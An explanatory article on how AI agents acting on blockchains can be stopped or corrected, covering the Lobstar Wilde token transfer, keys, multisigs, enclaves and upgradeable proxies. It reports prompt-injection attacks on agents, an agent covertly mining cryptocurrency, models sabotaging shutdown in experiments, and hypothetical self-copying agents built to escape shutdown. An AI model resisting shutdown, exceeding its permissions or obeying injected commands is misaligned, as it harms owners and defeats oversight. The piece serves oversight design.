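# Stopping and correcting AI agents on blockchains: upgrades, timelocks, guardians and emergency pauses

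## Why an AI agent's actions on a blockchain are hard to undo

A blockchain is a shared record of who owns what. Many computers keep identical copies of it, and no single company or government runs them all. People use blockchains mostly to hold and exchange digital money. Since about 2024, a growing number have given access to AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that choose and carry out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. An agent with a blockchain account can trade, lend, pay people and use programs stored on the chain. Its mistakes are hard to undo because there is no ordinary procedure for reversing a completed blockchain transaction, and there is usually no bank to ask for help. Developers have responded with several ways to stop or correct an agent, including replaceable code, mandatory delays, emergency pauses, automatic limits and powers to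 freeze funds.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

On 22 February 2026, an AI agent named Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger all its holdings of a token, worth several hundred thousand dollars on paper. Nik Pash, an engineer at OpenAI, had launched the agent two days earlier with $50,000 in SOL (the currency of the Solana blockchain), an account on the social network X and the goal of turning the money into $1 million. Strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR and gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply. When a user of X asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent tried to send about that much in LOBSTAR. It sent 52,439,283 tokens instead, according to the ChainCatcher article *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars* (Chloe, 2026).

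*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which Pash published as pashpashpash, traces the error to a crash that morning, when the name of a software tool exceeded a 200-character limit. The crash forced him to start a new session and wiped the old conversation, which held the agent's only record of the 5% gift. According to Pash, the agent read its old transcripts and picked up its habit of tipping beggars. It bought about $300 of LOBSTAR, checked its balance after the purchase instead of before, and treated all 52 million tokens as what it had just bought. One X user guessed instead that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens and had misread the decimal places, and several news reports repeated the guess as fact. Pash's account fits the facts better, since the transfer emptied the wallet of LOBSTAR and a misplaced decimal point would have matched the exact balance only by luck.

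Reports value the gift at between $250,000 and $450,000, partly because the price was moving fast and reporters took it at different moments. ForkLog, a crypto news site, gives about $250,000 at the time of the transfer and $440,000 when its article was published. Reports also disagree about the value at the time of the transfer. *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile* (Godbole, 2026) cites a transaction record, posted by the agent, that shows $441,788. All of these figures multiply the number of tokens by the latest price, which is a poor measure of a holding this large because selling 5% of a thinly traded token drives its price down during the sale. The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes and got around $40,000, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. MEXC's unsigned *SOL AI bot misfires, sends $250k LOBSTAR, holder nets ~$6k* (2026)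 says the recipient put much of that into a new token that promptly collapsed, and ended up with a few thousand dollars, but it doesn't say who made the estimate.

Godbole reports that some X users suspected a publicity stunt. Pash at first suspected an attack but found none. Whatever the motive, the transfer was valid under the network's rules, so he had nobody to appeal to.

### Accounts, keys and finality

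A bank keeps its own ledger, so its staff can correct an entry or ask another bank to correct one. On a blockchain, the nearest thing to a bank account is an address with a balance, controlled with a private key, which is a long secret number. To make a payment, the owner's software writes a transaction that moves an amount to another address, and signs it with the key. The network's computers, called nodes, check that the signature matches the owner's address and that the balance is large enough. They then agree on the order of transactions and add them to the record in batches called blocks.

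The network does not check whether the sender of a transaction made a mistake or is a person. Anyone can generate a key without permission, and the network treats a program that holds an account's key as the account's owner. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies combine, lists irreversibility and accounts without registration or identification among the features of cryptocurrency most directly relevant to AI.

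Finality is the point after which a blockchain's ordinary rules no longer allow a transaction to be undone. On Bitcoin it arrives gradually, as each new block added after a transaction makes that transaction more expensive to reverse. Ethereum, the blockchain best known for running programs, has an explicit step in which nodes that have put down deposits vote to finalize blocks. Reversing a finalized block would require forfeiting a large share of those deposits. Even before finality, the sender has no right to cancel a transaction that is already in a block. It can be undone only if someone rewrites the chain's recent history.

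### Contracts, multisigs and DAOs

Much of the money on blockchains sits in smart contracts, which are programs stored on the chain that hold assets and run as written when someone calls them. A smart contract has an address and a balance but no private key, so assets can leave it only in the ways its code allows. In a lending market, for example, depositors put tokens into the contract, borrowers take them out against collateral, and the code sets the interest rate based on how much of the pool is on loan.

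A call to a contract either runs to the end or fails, and if it fails, the network discards every change the call made except the fee. Designers can therefore write a condition into a contract, such as a maximum transfer size, so that any call that breaks it fails. After a call has succeeded, they have far fewer options, because the contract can send money back only if its code can still move that money.

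To avoid giving one person full control of an account, people use a multisig, an account that acts only when at least *k* of its *n* key holders sign. Raising *k* makes theft harder but also makes it easier for the account to get stuck. A thief needs *k* keys to take control, while *n* − *k* + 1 lost keys or absent holders are enough to block every transaction. In a 4-of-7 multisig, both numbers are four. With 2-of-7, two corrupt holders could empty the account, and with 6-of-7, two unavailable holders could block it.

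A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that governs contracts and funds by votes recorded on a blockchain, usually weighted by how many of the group's tokens each member holds. In a common arrangement, a proposal contains the exact contract calls its author wants made. If the vote passes, the DAO's contract makes those calls automatically, so no director can quietly decline to carry out the decision. DAOs vary a good deal in how widely they spread power in practice, and Allen and colleagues note that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralised in name only.

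### What an AI agent adds to a trading bot

Automated trading on blockchains is older than AI agents. An ordinary trading bot follows rules its author wrote, such as buying a token on one exchange and selling it on another when it costs 1% less on the first. Such a bot can lose money very quickly, but its author can list every action it might take, and when it goes wrong, there is a faulty line of code to fix.

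An agent built on a language model takes an instruction in plain words, plans its own steps and chooses among tools, which may include a wallet, a web browser and a social media account. Nobody has listed all the actions it might take. Any stranger on X could write to Lobstar Wilde, and one such message set off the transfer. The agent's response also depended on its memory, which was missing a fact about its balance. Within minutes of the restart, pashpashpash writes, the agent seemed to him indistinguishable from its earlier self. He looked it over just before the mistake and did not notice that the fact was missing.

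Agents can also fail because someone attacks them or because they act without instructions. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) discusses an example of each alongside Lobstar Wilde's honest error. An attacker slipped commands to an agent called AIxbt and made it send about $100,000 worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, which no one had told it to do. A person trying to stop an agent might not know at first which kind of failure it is, and blockchain transfers settle whatever the cause.

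### Four meanings of correction

"Correcting" an agent can mean four different things, and a mechanism that achieves one of them may do nothing for the others.

The simplest option is to stop the agent by shutting down the program or taking away its key. Pash could have done this at any time but chose not to, and the agent spent the rest of the day paying strangers $500 each to run errands.

An agent's actions can keep having effects after the agent is switched off. A contract it has put on the chain keeps accepting deposits, and a proposal it has submitted keeps moving towards execution. To stop these effects, someone needs separate power over the contract or the queue of proposals.

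People may also mean changing the rules for next time. Pash learned to check a balance before and after a transaction, and Chloe describes developers who let agents make small payments freely but require several signatures, or a delay, for payments above a threshold. A threshold like that would probably have caught a transfer a thousand times larger than the agent's usual tips.

The last of the four tasks, restoring what was lost, is by far the hardest on a blockchain. An agent's owners can reserve the powers needed for the other three if they plan ahead, but restoration means taking assets from an account whose key belongs to somebody else. It also quickly gets harder as the assets change hands. Once the recipient had sold the LOBSTAR, the tokens belonged to buyers who had no part in the mistake, and taking them back would have wronged those buyers. Lobstar Wilde did not get the 52 million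 tokens back. Its wallet did climb above $300,000 by the end of the weekend, because publicity drove trading and the agent earned a fee on each trade, but this was luck and came at other traders' expense.

### Marino and Juels's argument

Marino and Juels make the fullest case that agents on blockchains pose a new kind of problem, basing it on four properties of the technology.

Sovereignty means that no bank or government can block a payment. Ordinary money passes through institutions that can monitor, halt or freeze it, while stopping a blockchain transaction would require controlling a majority of the network's nodes. Immutability means that nobody can erase a transaction once the nodes have accepted it, and that a smart contract's code ordinarily stays the same after it is published. Pseudonymity means that accounts are identified by addresses rather than names, which makes it hard to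 trace a harmful contract to the agent behind it, or even to tell that an agent is involved. Trustless exchange means that a contract pays automatically once its conditions are met, so two parties can do business without knowing or trusting each other.

In a scenario from Marino and Juels, an operator tells an agent to increase its holdings however it sees fit, and the agent publishes a contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Nobody can delete the contract, so it keeps drawing in victims even after someone shuts the agent down. Investigators struggle to connect the contract to the agent, so the agent may be free to publish more. The agent can then spend the proceeds on hiring people who would never knowingly work for it, because a contract guarantees their pay. Marino and Juels call these three dangers autonomy, anonymity and automaticity, and argue that none of them arises when an agent uses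 ordinary money.

Marino and Juels concede that an agent's actions on a blockchain can sometimes be blocked or reversed. Cryptocurrency has to be exchanged for ordinary money somewhere, and exchanges can identify customers and refuse them. The issuers of stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady price, usually one dollar, can block an address or freeze its funds. The people who run a blockchain can agree to rewrite its history, as Ethereum's did in 2016 after a theft from an early DAO. Some contracts contain "escape hatches", functions that let an authorised party halt or change them. Marino and Juels also describe a way around each of the commercial controls, such as using lax exchanges or mixers, which blend many users' funds to hide their origin. They note that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers despite the freezes.

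How much the concessions matter depends on who chose the contracts and the assets. Some developers put an agent beyond its operator's reach by sealing its key inside protected hardware, where even they cannot read it. If such an agent has some reason to avoid control, it can pick tokens with no issuer and exchanges with no checks, and the argument holds up well. The argument is much weaker for an agent that works inside contracts its owners designed, because immutability is then a default that the owners can set aside before they hand over any money. Marino and Juels more or less accept this, remarking that their own proposed defences, which include spending limits, multisigs with human signers and kill switches in contracts, often work through the gaps they have conceded.

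It is less clear that AI agents cause new kinds of harm. Human fraudsters ran pyramid schemes through smart contracts years ago, and a critic could say that agents merely do the same with less effort. Marino and Juels reply that agents operate at a greater scale, make errors of their own, and pursue intermediate goals that nobody set them. That seems right, but it concerns how often and how fast harm will happen. The same runaway contract is equally hard to stop whether a person or an agent wrote it.

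### An invented treasury

Suppose a DAO lets an AI agent move its $50 million treasury between lending markets in search of the best interest rate. The members have approved a list of markets, and the agent's moves among them take effect immediately. Any change to this arrangement, such as adding a market or replacing a contract's code, needs a vote and then waits 48 hours in a timelock, a contract that holds an approved action in public view for a fixed time before anyone can execute it. The DAO also has a guardian, a 4-of-7 multisig whose emergency powers are limited to pausing the treasury contract and canceling actions waiting in the timelock.

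Suppose a thief finds a flaw in one of the approved markets and begins borrowing its deposits against worthless collateral. As the pool empties, the market's code raises the interest rate. The agent, which is looking for high rates, moves $10 million in, and the thief borrows that too. If four of the seven key holders respond quickly, the guardian can pause the treasury before the agent sends any of the other $40 million. The members can also vote to remove the market from the approved list, but the change takes effect two days after the vote. By then the $10 million is in an account that only the thief has the key to. Unless the money is still in a stablecoin whose issuer will freeze it, the DAO can do little except ask the thief to return it.

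## What can be stopped: the agent's program, its keys and the contracts it uses

An agent on a blockchain consists of several parts that different people control, and stopping one may leave the others running. For example, when a guardian pauses a DAO's treasury, the agent keeps running because it still has its server and its key. It can still use any money or permissions it has elsewhere.

### The parts of an agent

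A language model only produces text. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law and engineering deal with emergency stops, Perez (2026) points out that a model asked to send an email only emits a request. A separate, conventional program has to carry it out.

The agent's program gives the model a description of the situation, gets back an instruction such as "move $2 million to market B", and sends the blockchain a matching transaction signed with the agent's key. The transaction calls a contract, and the call succeeds only if the agent's account has permission to make it. Some agents also publish their own contracts.

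| Part | Who can stop it | How | What goes on afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The company that serves it, or whoever runs a downloaded copy | Refuse the program's requests | The program can finish instructions it already has, or switch to another model |
| Running program | Whoever controls the server | Shut the program down | Signed transactions can still go through, and loans and deposits stay open. Anyone with a copy of the program and the key can restart it |
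| Signing key | Whoever holds every copy | Delete the copies, or first move the money to a new account | Contracts the agent published keep running, and so do approvals that let other contracts withdraw its tokens |
| Account permissions | The owners of the account or treasury contract | Send a transaction that removes the agent's key | Completed trades stand, and the agent keeps any other accounts |
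| Contracts it calls | A guardian or owner named in the code | Pause the contract | The agent can use other contracts |
| Contracts it has published | Nobody, unless the code gives someone the power | Use whatever pause or closing function the code contains | Without such a function, the contract accepts calls indefinitely |

Perez lists six places to halt an AI agent of any kind, from the model down to the power supply. Halting the agent at any of them will not undo messages, payments or changed records, which Perez calls a "blind spot".

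### Switching off the treasury agent

If a contractor who runs the agent's server for the DAO sees the agent behaving oddly and shuts the server down, the program stops at once. But a transaction it signed a few seconds earlier may still be waiting for a place in a block, and the network will process it even if the program is no longer running. On Ethereum, the holder of a key can usually replace a waiting transaction by signing another with the same sequence number and a higher fee. A contractor who destroys the key loses this way to cancel the agent's last transactions. The treasury's deposits also stay in whichever markets the agent last chose, with nothing monitoring those markets for trouble.

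The members can also revoke the agent's permission to move treasury money, after a vote and the 48-hour wait. Any contract the agent has already published keeps running even then, like the pyramid scheme that Marino and Juels imagined.

The guardian's pause is quicker, since it needs only four signatures, and it stops the agent from moving any of the treasury's money. But the agent can still spend the ether it keeps in its own account for transaction fees, publish contracts and trade on other platforms. Stopping the agent completely therefore requires action by the contractor, the guardian and the members, who work at very different speeds.

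### An operator's server and an operator's key

The simplest way to run an agent is for one person to control both the server and the key, as Nik Pash did with Lobstar Wilde. That person can stop the program in seconds. If the operator rents the model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the company can also stop the agent by closing the account. It can't do this if the operator downloads a model and runs it themselves.

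The operator who can stop the agent can also take the money. A DAO that hands $50 million to an agent on a contractor's server is trusting the contractor not to steal it and to be awake when something goes wrong.

### A limited permission that the owners can revoke

A smart account is a smart contract that serves as an account, so its code determines which transactions go through. Its owners keep keys with full powers and register a separate key for the agent. They can restrict the agent's key to certain contracts and functions, cap the amounts it can move and set an expiry date. The account's code checks each instruction from the agent and rejects any that breaks these limits. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which classifies blockchain agents by autonomy, calls agents with such limits semi-autonomous and reserves "fully autonomous" for agents that manage their own funds and sign without approval.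 The invented treasury also limits its agent this way, with the permission written into the treasury contract.

An ordinary account is permanently tied to one key, and its owner can never be sure of having deleted every copy. The owners of a smart account can remove the agent's key from the list of authorized keys, which makes every copy useless.

Revocation also works without the agent's cooperation, which matters because telling a model to accept shutdown is unreliable. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, with thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most of the models were more likely to resist when the order to allow shutdown was in their standing instructions, which take priority over anything a user types. These tests were contrived, and the rate was about 16% in a benchmark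 of more ordinary situations. Agents can also obey the wrong person. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A smart account acts only on a valid signature, regardless of display names or arguments.

Revoking the agent's permission is itself a transaction, so it takes effect only when a block includes it, and the agent may complete a transfer first. The owners must also make sure that the agent cannot edit permissions, or it could restore its own.

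### An agent with its own key

Some developers want an agent whose funds nobody can steal, including themselves. They run it in an enclave, a protected area of a processor that keeps a program's memory encrypted, so that even the machine's owner cannot read the program's secrets or alter the program. The program generates a private key inside the enclave and never reveals it.

For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed thirteen people with experience of deploying such agents and analysed ten recorded talks. They found that the main motive for making these agents was distrust of other people. One developer said users trust the agents because a person holding the key might suddenly sell everything, but the agent's makers cannot. Most of the interviewees build or fund this technology, so the study is better evidence of why people make these agents than of how the agents behave.

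Attestation lets outsiders check that a program is running in an enclave. As the program loads, the processor computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. The processor then uses a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer to sign a statement containing the hash. Anyone can check the signature, hash the published code and see whether the two hashes match.

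A match proves which program is running, but not that it will act sensibly. A developer interviewed by Hu and colleagues described an attack on Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue their own tokens and create successor agents. Attackers flooded an agent's social media feed with posts about "Betty's token" until the agent treated the token as its own. Attestation would not have detected the attack, because nobody had changed the code.

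Enclaves protect a program from spying and tampering, but whoever owns the machine can still switch it off. Hu and colleagues say that enclave agents have no kill switch by default and that the people who deploy them cannot shut them down, but the second claim is too strong. In their survey of trusted computing, Allen and colleagues treat availability as a separate property, which they say blockchains provide. A developer in the interviews said that most of today's agents also fail when someone cuts off their data feeds or their access to a model.

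Another interviewee said it is technically very difficult to prove that an agent has shut down permanently and will not start up somewhere else. Spore.fun's developers built in a switch that makes the server stop running an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. This removes agents that lose money, but it would not stop an agent that prospered by fraud.

### Lists of approved programs

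A DAO can keep some control over an agent running in an enclave by deciding which programs may have the agent's key. dstack, an open-source framework for running software in enclaves, supports this. The AI companies OpenRouter and NEAR AI use dstack in production.

If an agent's key exists in only one machine, a hardware failure destroys the key and strands the money. In dstack, a separate key service, which itself runs in an enclave, derives the keys for each application and hands them to approved programs. Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS*, a guide from a company that rents out enclaves, describes what happens when a program starts:

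1. The processor produces a signed statement containing the program's hash and an identifier for the machine.
2. The key service checks the signature against Intel's root certificates.
3. The key service reads a contract on the blockchain that lists the approved program hashes and the approved machines.
4. If the program and the machine are both on the lists, the key service sends the keys over a protected connection. Otherwise the program never receives them.

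The hash covers the full configuration, including the start-up scripts and the names of the settings the program may read, so changing even one component's version number produces a different hash. According to zkSecurity's audit *Phala dstack*, the system records this hash before the program receives any keys, which prevents a program from collecting the keys first and identifying itself later. If the agent calls a model on someone else's server, the hash covers the program that makes the call but not the model.

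The contract's owner can add and remove entries. The wallet that set up the contract owns it at first, but can transfer ownership to a multisig, a timelock or a DAO. To update its agent, a DAO adds the new version's hash and starts that version, which receives the keys because they belong to the application as a whole. To retire the agent, the DAO removes the hash, and the key service stops giving keys to that version.

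Removing a version affects only copies started afterwards, because the check takes place at start-up. A copy that is already running has its keys in memory, and nothing in the procedure takes them back, so it can keep working until something interrupts it. To retire an agent for good, the DAO needs to remove the version and get the machine's operator to switch off the running copy. If the operator switched it off but the version stayed approved, the agent could restart on another approved machine. Doing both largely addresses the interviewee's worry about agents that start up again, since a restarted copy would have no key.

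Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* recommends that production systems put changes to the list through a multisig of five to seven signers and then a timelock of 24 to 72 hours. The delay deliberately applies to emergency removals too, and Phala advises users to plan for it. Delaying additions makes sense, because anyone who can approve a new program can approve one that sends them all the money. Delaying removals protects much less and leaves a faulty agent eligible for its keys for days. Since any contract can own the list, a DAO could write one that delays additions but lets its guardian remove a version immediately.

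### Self-sovereign agents

An enclave agent whose program list belongs to nobody would be close to what Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call self-sovereign. They use the term for an AI system that plans, decides and acts online without continuing human involvement, and they give it four properties. Operational independence means that it works without real-time oversight. Resource autonomy means that it obtains and spends the resources it needs to keep running, without a fixed sponsor. Persistence means that it can move or copy itself between computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means that it changes its methods and tools as conditions change.

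Qu and colleagues arrange agents in four levels, which differ mainly in how hard they are to stop. At Level 1 a human sponsor pays for everything and can end the agent by closing the program or withdrawing its credentials. An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue covers its costs:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(inference) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries)

Here *R* is revenue over a period such as a week, and each *C* is a cost over the same period. Inference means running the model, and the retry cost is the money spent on failed attempts. Cutting off a Level 2 agent's funding no longer stops it, but shutting down its host does. A Level 3 agent rents new servers and copies itself onto them, so it survives if it starts copies faster than others remove them, for example eleven a day when cloud companies delete ten. A Level 4 agent also rewrites its own tools and strategies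 in response to countermeasures.

No existing system fully has all four properties. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the artist Andy Ayrey created in 2024, has a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and agents built with the ElizaOS framework can hold wallets and act without continuous supervision. These systems therefore have much operational independence and some resource autonomy. Spore.fun's agents also have limited persistence because they produce successors, but they run on servers whose operators can switch them off. Qu and colleagues judge all these systems to be economically and adaptively limited, because most earn money in only one way, usually by issuing joke tokens, and a change in a platform's policy could end that income.

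They also cite a 2025 benchmark in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance jobs. That result is now too old to be good evidence of what agents can earn. Their other argument is stronger. To keep itself going, an agent only needs to be profitable some of the time, in some narrow line of work.

Running out of money does not end such an agent either. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a speculative design work about agents that outlive their owners, notes that a bankrupt agent is only frozen. Anyone can revive it by sending it funds, even decades later, if the infrastructure it runs on still exists.

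### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez separates four dimensions of a stop: what can technically be interrupted, who has the authority to interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. In the invented treasury, the code determines what the guardian can pause and how many holders must sign. The DAO has not decided how suspicious a transfer must look before the holders act, or whether they should trust an outside analyst who notices the problem first.

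Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often people stop harmful AI. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately coded 1,400 incidents using fixed instructions, recording whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved disagreements with a set procedure and decided some of the harder cases himself. He then excluded the incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these, or about 80%.

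In 340 of those 972 incidents, someone could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, nobody had set up a way to stop the system, though one was possible in principle. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126. For agentic systems, however, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. People still stopped agentic systems more often than others, in 32% of incidents compared with 18% for systems with no autonomy.

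The 80% figure is not the chance that a dangerous system will go unstopped, because the database collects things that went wrong and is less likely to include a quiet, successful stop. Perez also did not count withdrawing a system after the harm was complete as a stop. In about 80% of incidents the two models agreed on what stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. When he re-examined 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, he changed five. The finding that authority was missing more often than technology depends heavily on classing deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. The results for agents are the least reliable, because the models were less consistent in judging autonomy and many of the "agents" were cars and robots. Only six of the 30 agentic cases with missing technology involved software agents.

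Built-in technical switches account for only 32 of the 241 successful stops, which may be the most useful result for a DAO. The rest came from companies, government agencies, courts and infrastructure providers, which can usually put pressure on a company that controls the system. A court order can stop an agent on a blockchain only if it reaches someone who holds a key, can call a pause function or controls the machine, so the power to stop it has to be in place beforehand. The 340 unused stops are also a warning, because a guardian can fail to use a working pause function.

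### A safe halted state

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state". Perez examined forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found that none defines a safe state for an agent or specifies the order in which to shut down its parts. He compares the problem to closing a chemical plant. Stopping an escalator is generally safe, but operators shut down a reactor in a fixed sequence because cutting its power can cause the explosion they are trying to prevent.

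Loans create the same difficulty for an agent on a blockchain. Suppose the DAO's members had also allowed their agent to borrow, and it has deposited $10 million of ether as collateral for a $7 million stablecoin loan. The lending market permits liquidation once a debt exceeds 80% of the value of its collateral, which happens here if the ether's value falls below $8.75 million. In a liquidation, an outsider repays part of the debt and receives collateral worth somewhat more. The agent avoids this by repaying some of the loan whenever the price of ether falls.

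Suppose that ether has dropped by 10%, leaving the collateral worth $9 million, and the guardian sees something suspicious and pauses the treasury. The agent can no longer steal the money, but it can't repay the loan either. The lending market belongs to someone else, so the pause doesn't stop it, and interest keeps adding to the debt. If ether falls by just under another 3%, the loan can be liquidated. A liquidator who repays half the debt and receives a 5% bonus pays $3.5 million and takes $3.675 million of ether, so the DAO loses $175,000 and has in effect sold ether during a slump. The guardian cannot prevent this, because it can only pause and cancel.

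An agent is safely halted when its positions will not deteriorate because the halt has blocked an action they need. For the treasury, this means that no transactions are pending, no loan is close to liquidation, and no leftover approvals let another contract withdraw tokens. Reaching this state may take several transactions, and an agent under suspicion should not be the one to send them. The DAO can prepare by adding exceptions to the pause that let the guardian repay the treasury's own debts or add collateral while every other payment stays blocked. Adding these exceptions during an emergency would take a vote and another 48 hours, and the loan would be unattended throughout.

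## Replacing code after deployment: upgradeable contracts

A DAO may need to change the code of its treasury contract to add exceptions to its pause or shorten its agent's list of markets. Ethereum has no procedure for editing the code at an address. But a contract can change its stored data, which can include the address of a second contract whose code the first one runs. Replacing that stored address changes how the first contract behaves, while its own address, balance and code stay the same. Developers call any such replacement an upgrade.

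### How a proxy works

An upgradeable contract is usually a pair of contracts. The proxy has the permanent address and holds the money and the data, while the implementation contains the rules. If the invented treasury works this way, a transfer by its agent goes through these steps:

1. The agent calls the proxy with the instruction to move $2 million to market B.
2. The proxy has no such function of its own, so it looks up the implementation's address in its storage.
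3. The proxy runs the implementation's code using an operation called delegatecall.
4. That code checks that the caller is the agent and that market B is on the list, and then sends $2 million of the proxy's money.
5. The proxy returns the result to the agent.

In an ordinary call from contract A to contract B, B's code reads and changes B's data. With delegatecall, B's code reads and changes A's data instead and treats whoever called A as the caller, as Palladino explains in a survey of upgrade methods for OpenZeppelin, whose contract code many projects reuse. To upgrade the treasury, an authorised party publishes a new implementation and points the proxy to it. The old implementation stays on the chain, but the proxy no longer runs it.

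The pointer needs a safe place in storage. A contract's storage is a row of 2^256 numbered slots, and Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, assigns variables to slots in order from zero. If the pointer were in slot 0, an implementation that kept its first variable there would overwrite it. Ethereum's *ERC-1967*, a technical standard, therefore puts the pointer in a slot whose number comes from a hash:

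slot = keccak256("eip1967.proxy.implementation") − 1

In hexadecimal this is 0x360894a13ba1a3210667c828492db98dca3e2076cc3735a920a3ca505d382bbc. Solidity also uses hashes to decide where to store some kinds of data. Subtracting 1 gives a number that nobody knows how to produce as a hash, so an attacker can't craft an entry that would be stored in the pointer's slot. The standard reserves another slot for the address of the admin, who may change the pointer. It also recommends that every change produce a public log entry named "Upgraded".

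These precautions protect only the pointer. The new code also has to use every other slot as the old code did. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how the EFVault contract kept its maximum deposit, a very large number, in one slot. The next version read that slot as a multiplier for valuing assets, and the inflated valuations cost about $5.1 million.

### Transparent, UUPS and beacon proxies

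Proxies differ mainly in where the upgrade function is, which determines who can use it and how it can fail.

| Type | Location of the upgrade function | Who can upgrade | What can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | The proxy, which accepts upgrades only from a separate admin contract | The owner of the admin contract | The admin contract cannot use the treasury's ordinary functions, and the proxy costs more to deploy |
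| UUPS | The implementation | Whoever the current implementation authorises | A version with a faulty check lets anyone upgrade, and a version with no upgrade function fixes the code permanently |
| Beacon | A third contract, the beacon, where many proxies look up the implementation's address | The beacon's owner | A bad version reaches every proxy at once |

Ethereum identifies a function by four bytes of a hash. Two functions with different names can have the same four bytes, so a call meant for the implementation could trigger a function in the proxy. A transparent proxy avoids this by accepting nothing but upgrades from its admin and forwarding everyone else's calls to the implementation.

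OpenZeppelin's *Proxies* documentation now recommends UUPS (Universal Upgradeable Proxy Standard), which is cheaper. OpenZeppelin's version blocks upgrades to an implementation that lacks the upgrade mechanism. Developers can bypass this check to permanently give up the power to upgrade.

A beacon would suit a DAO that ran fifty identical treasuries, one per agent. Many contracts share code even without beacons. Wang and colleagues found that 65,196 upgraded contracts on Ethereum had gone through only 7,123 distinct sequences of versions, so one flawed implementation can expose thousands of contracts.

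### Removing a market from the agent's list

Suppose the treasury's developers wrote the names of markets A, B and C into the implementation, and C is the market where the thief borrowed the DAO's $10 million. Removing C takes five steps:

1. The developers write version 2, which rejects deposits into C, and publish it at a new address. It has no effect yet.
2. A member proposes a call to the upgrade function that contains the new address. Other members can compare the two versions line by line.
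3. The vote passes, and the timelock holds the call for 48 hours.
4. Someone executes the call, and the proxy's pointer changes. The remaining $40 million does not move, because the proxy held it all along.
5. The next time the agent tries to deposit into C, the call fails.

Version 2 should still allow withdrawals from C. Otherwise the DAO would need another upgrade to collect anything the market later recovered. The developers should also keep the names and inputs of the functions that other programs call. In May 2023 an upgrade at Aave, a large lending market, removed a function that other contracts depended on. About $110 million was inaccessible for a week, according to Wang and colleagues.

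The upgrade changes what future calls can do. It does not recover the $10 million or affect market C, which belongs to someone else and can keep taking deposits from other people. Any contract the agent published without a proxy also stays unchanged. To stop the agent from sending more money to C during the 48-hour wait, the guardian would have to pause the treasury, which would also block any other treasury transactions that might be needed.

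The agent also still looks for the highest rate, so if a thief starts emptying market B, it will send money there for the same reason it sent money to C. To correct that, the DAO has to change the agent's instructions or program, or write a rule into the treasury that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, such as a limit on the share of the money in any one market.

### Changing a setting instead of the code

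The developers could have made this correction much simpler by keeping the list of markets in the treasury's data and adding a function, callable only by the timelock, that removes a market. Nobody would have to write, test or audit new code, and members could judge the proposal by reading one address. Removing the wrong market by mistake would also be less serious than deploying a faulty implementation, which could expose the whole $50 million.

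Some settings are dangerous, though. For example, anyone who can add a market to the list can add their own contract that keeps whatever the agent deposits. Settings also allow only the changes that the designers foresaw. If the fault is in the code that checks the list, the DAO has to replace that code.

Lawyers have long distinguished between altering an agreement and cancelling it. Marino and Juels (2016), in *Setting Standards for Altering and Undoing Smart Contracts*, adapted four tools from contract law. Termination and rescission undo an agreement, while modification and reformation change its terms. The law can apply these tools passively, since it only has to stop enforcing the old agreement, but a smart contract goes on paying regardless of what a court thinks. Marino and Juels therefore require the contract itself to meet several standards:

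- Undoing must halt all automatic performance. Altering must halt the old terms and start the new ones at the same moment, which they compare to using a scalpel instead of an axe.
- Only the rightful party can trigger the change: the holder of a right reserved in the contract, all the parties together, or a court.
- Any conditions on the change, such as a fee, must be satisfied first.
- The contract must automatically compensate for what either side has already done under the terms it removes.

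Removing market C meets the standard on timing, because a single transaction ends the old rule and starts the new one. The standard is harder to meet on compensation. Marino and Juels suggest recording how much of the contract each party has performed and paying out accordingly at the end, but this works only while the contract still has the money. A majority in a DAO vote can also impose new terms on everyone else, so the vote is closer to a clause that lets one party amend a contract alone than to an agreement among all the parties. Marino and Juels note that courts do not always uphold such clauses.

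For the axe, they suggested selfdestruct, an Ethereum operation that sent a contract's balance to a chosen address and deleted its code.

### The Parity library, 2017

Parity, an Ethereum software company, offered a multisig wallet. OpenZeppelin's *Parity Wallet Hack Reloaded* shows that each customer's wallet was a small contract that used delegatecall to run code from one shared library. The library's address was fixed in each wallet's code, so nobody could switch the wallets to a different library. In 2017 a call to the library's selfdestruct function deleted it, which left more than 500,000 ether permanently out of reach.

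An ordinary contract sets its owner in a constructor, code that runs once, when the contract is deployed. Constructors do not work for proxies, because an implementation's constructor would write to the implementation's own storage rather than the proxy's. Developers instead use an ordinary function that someone has to call on each new contract. If the developers forget, a stranger can call it and become the owner.

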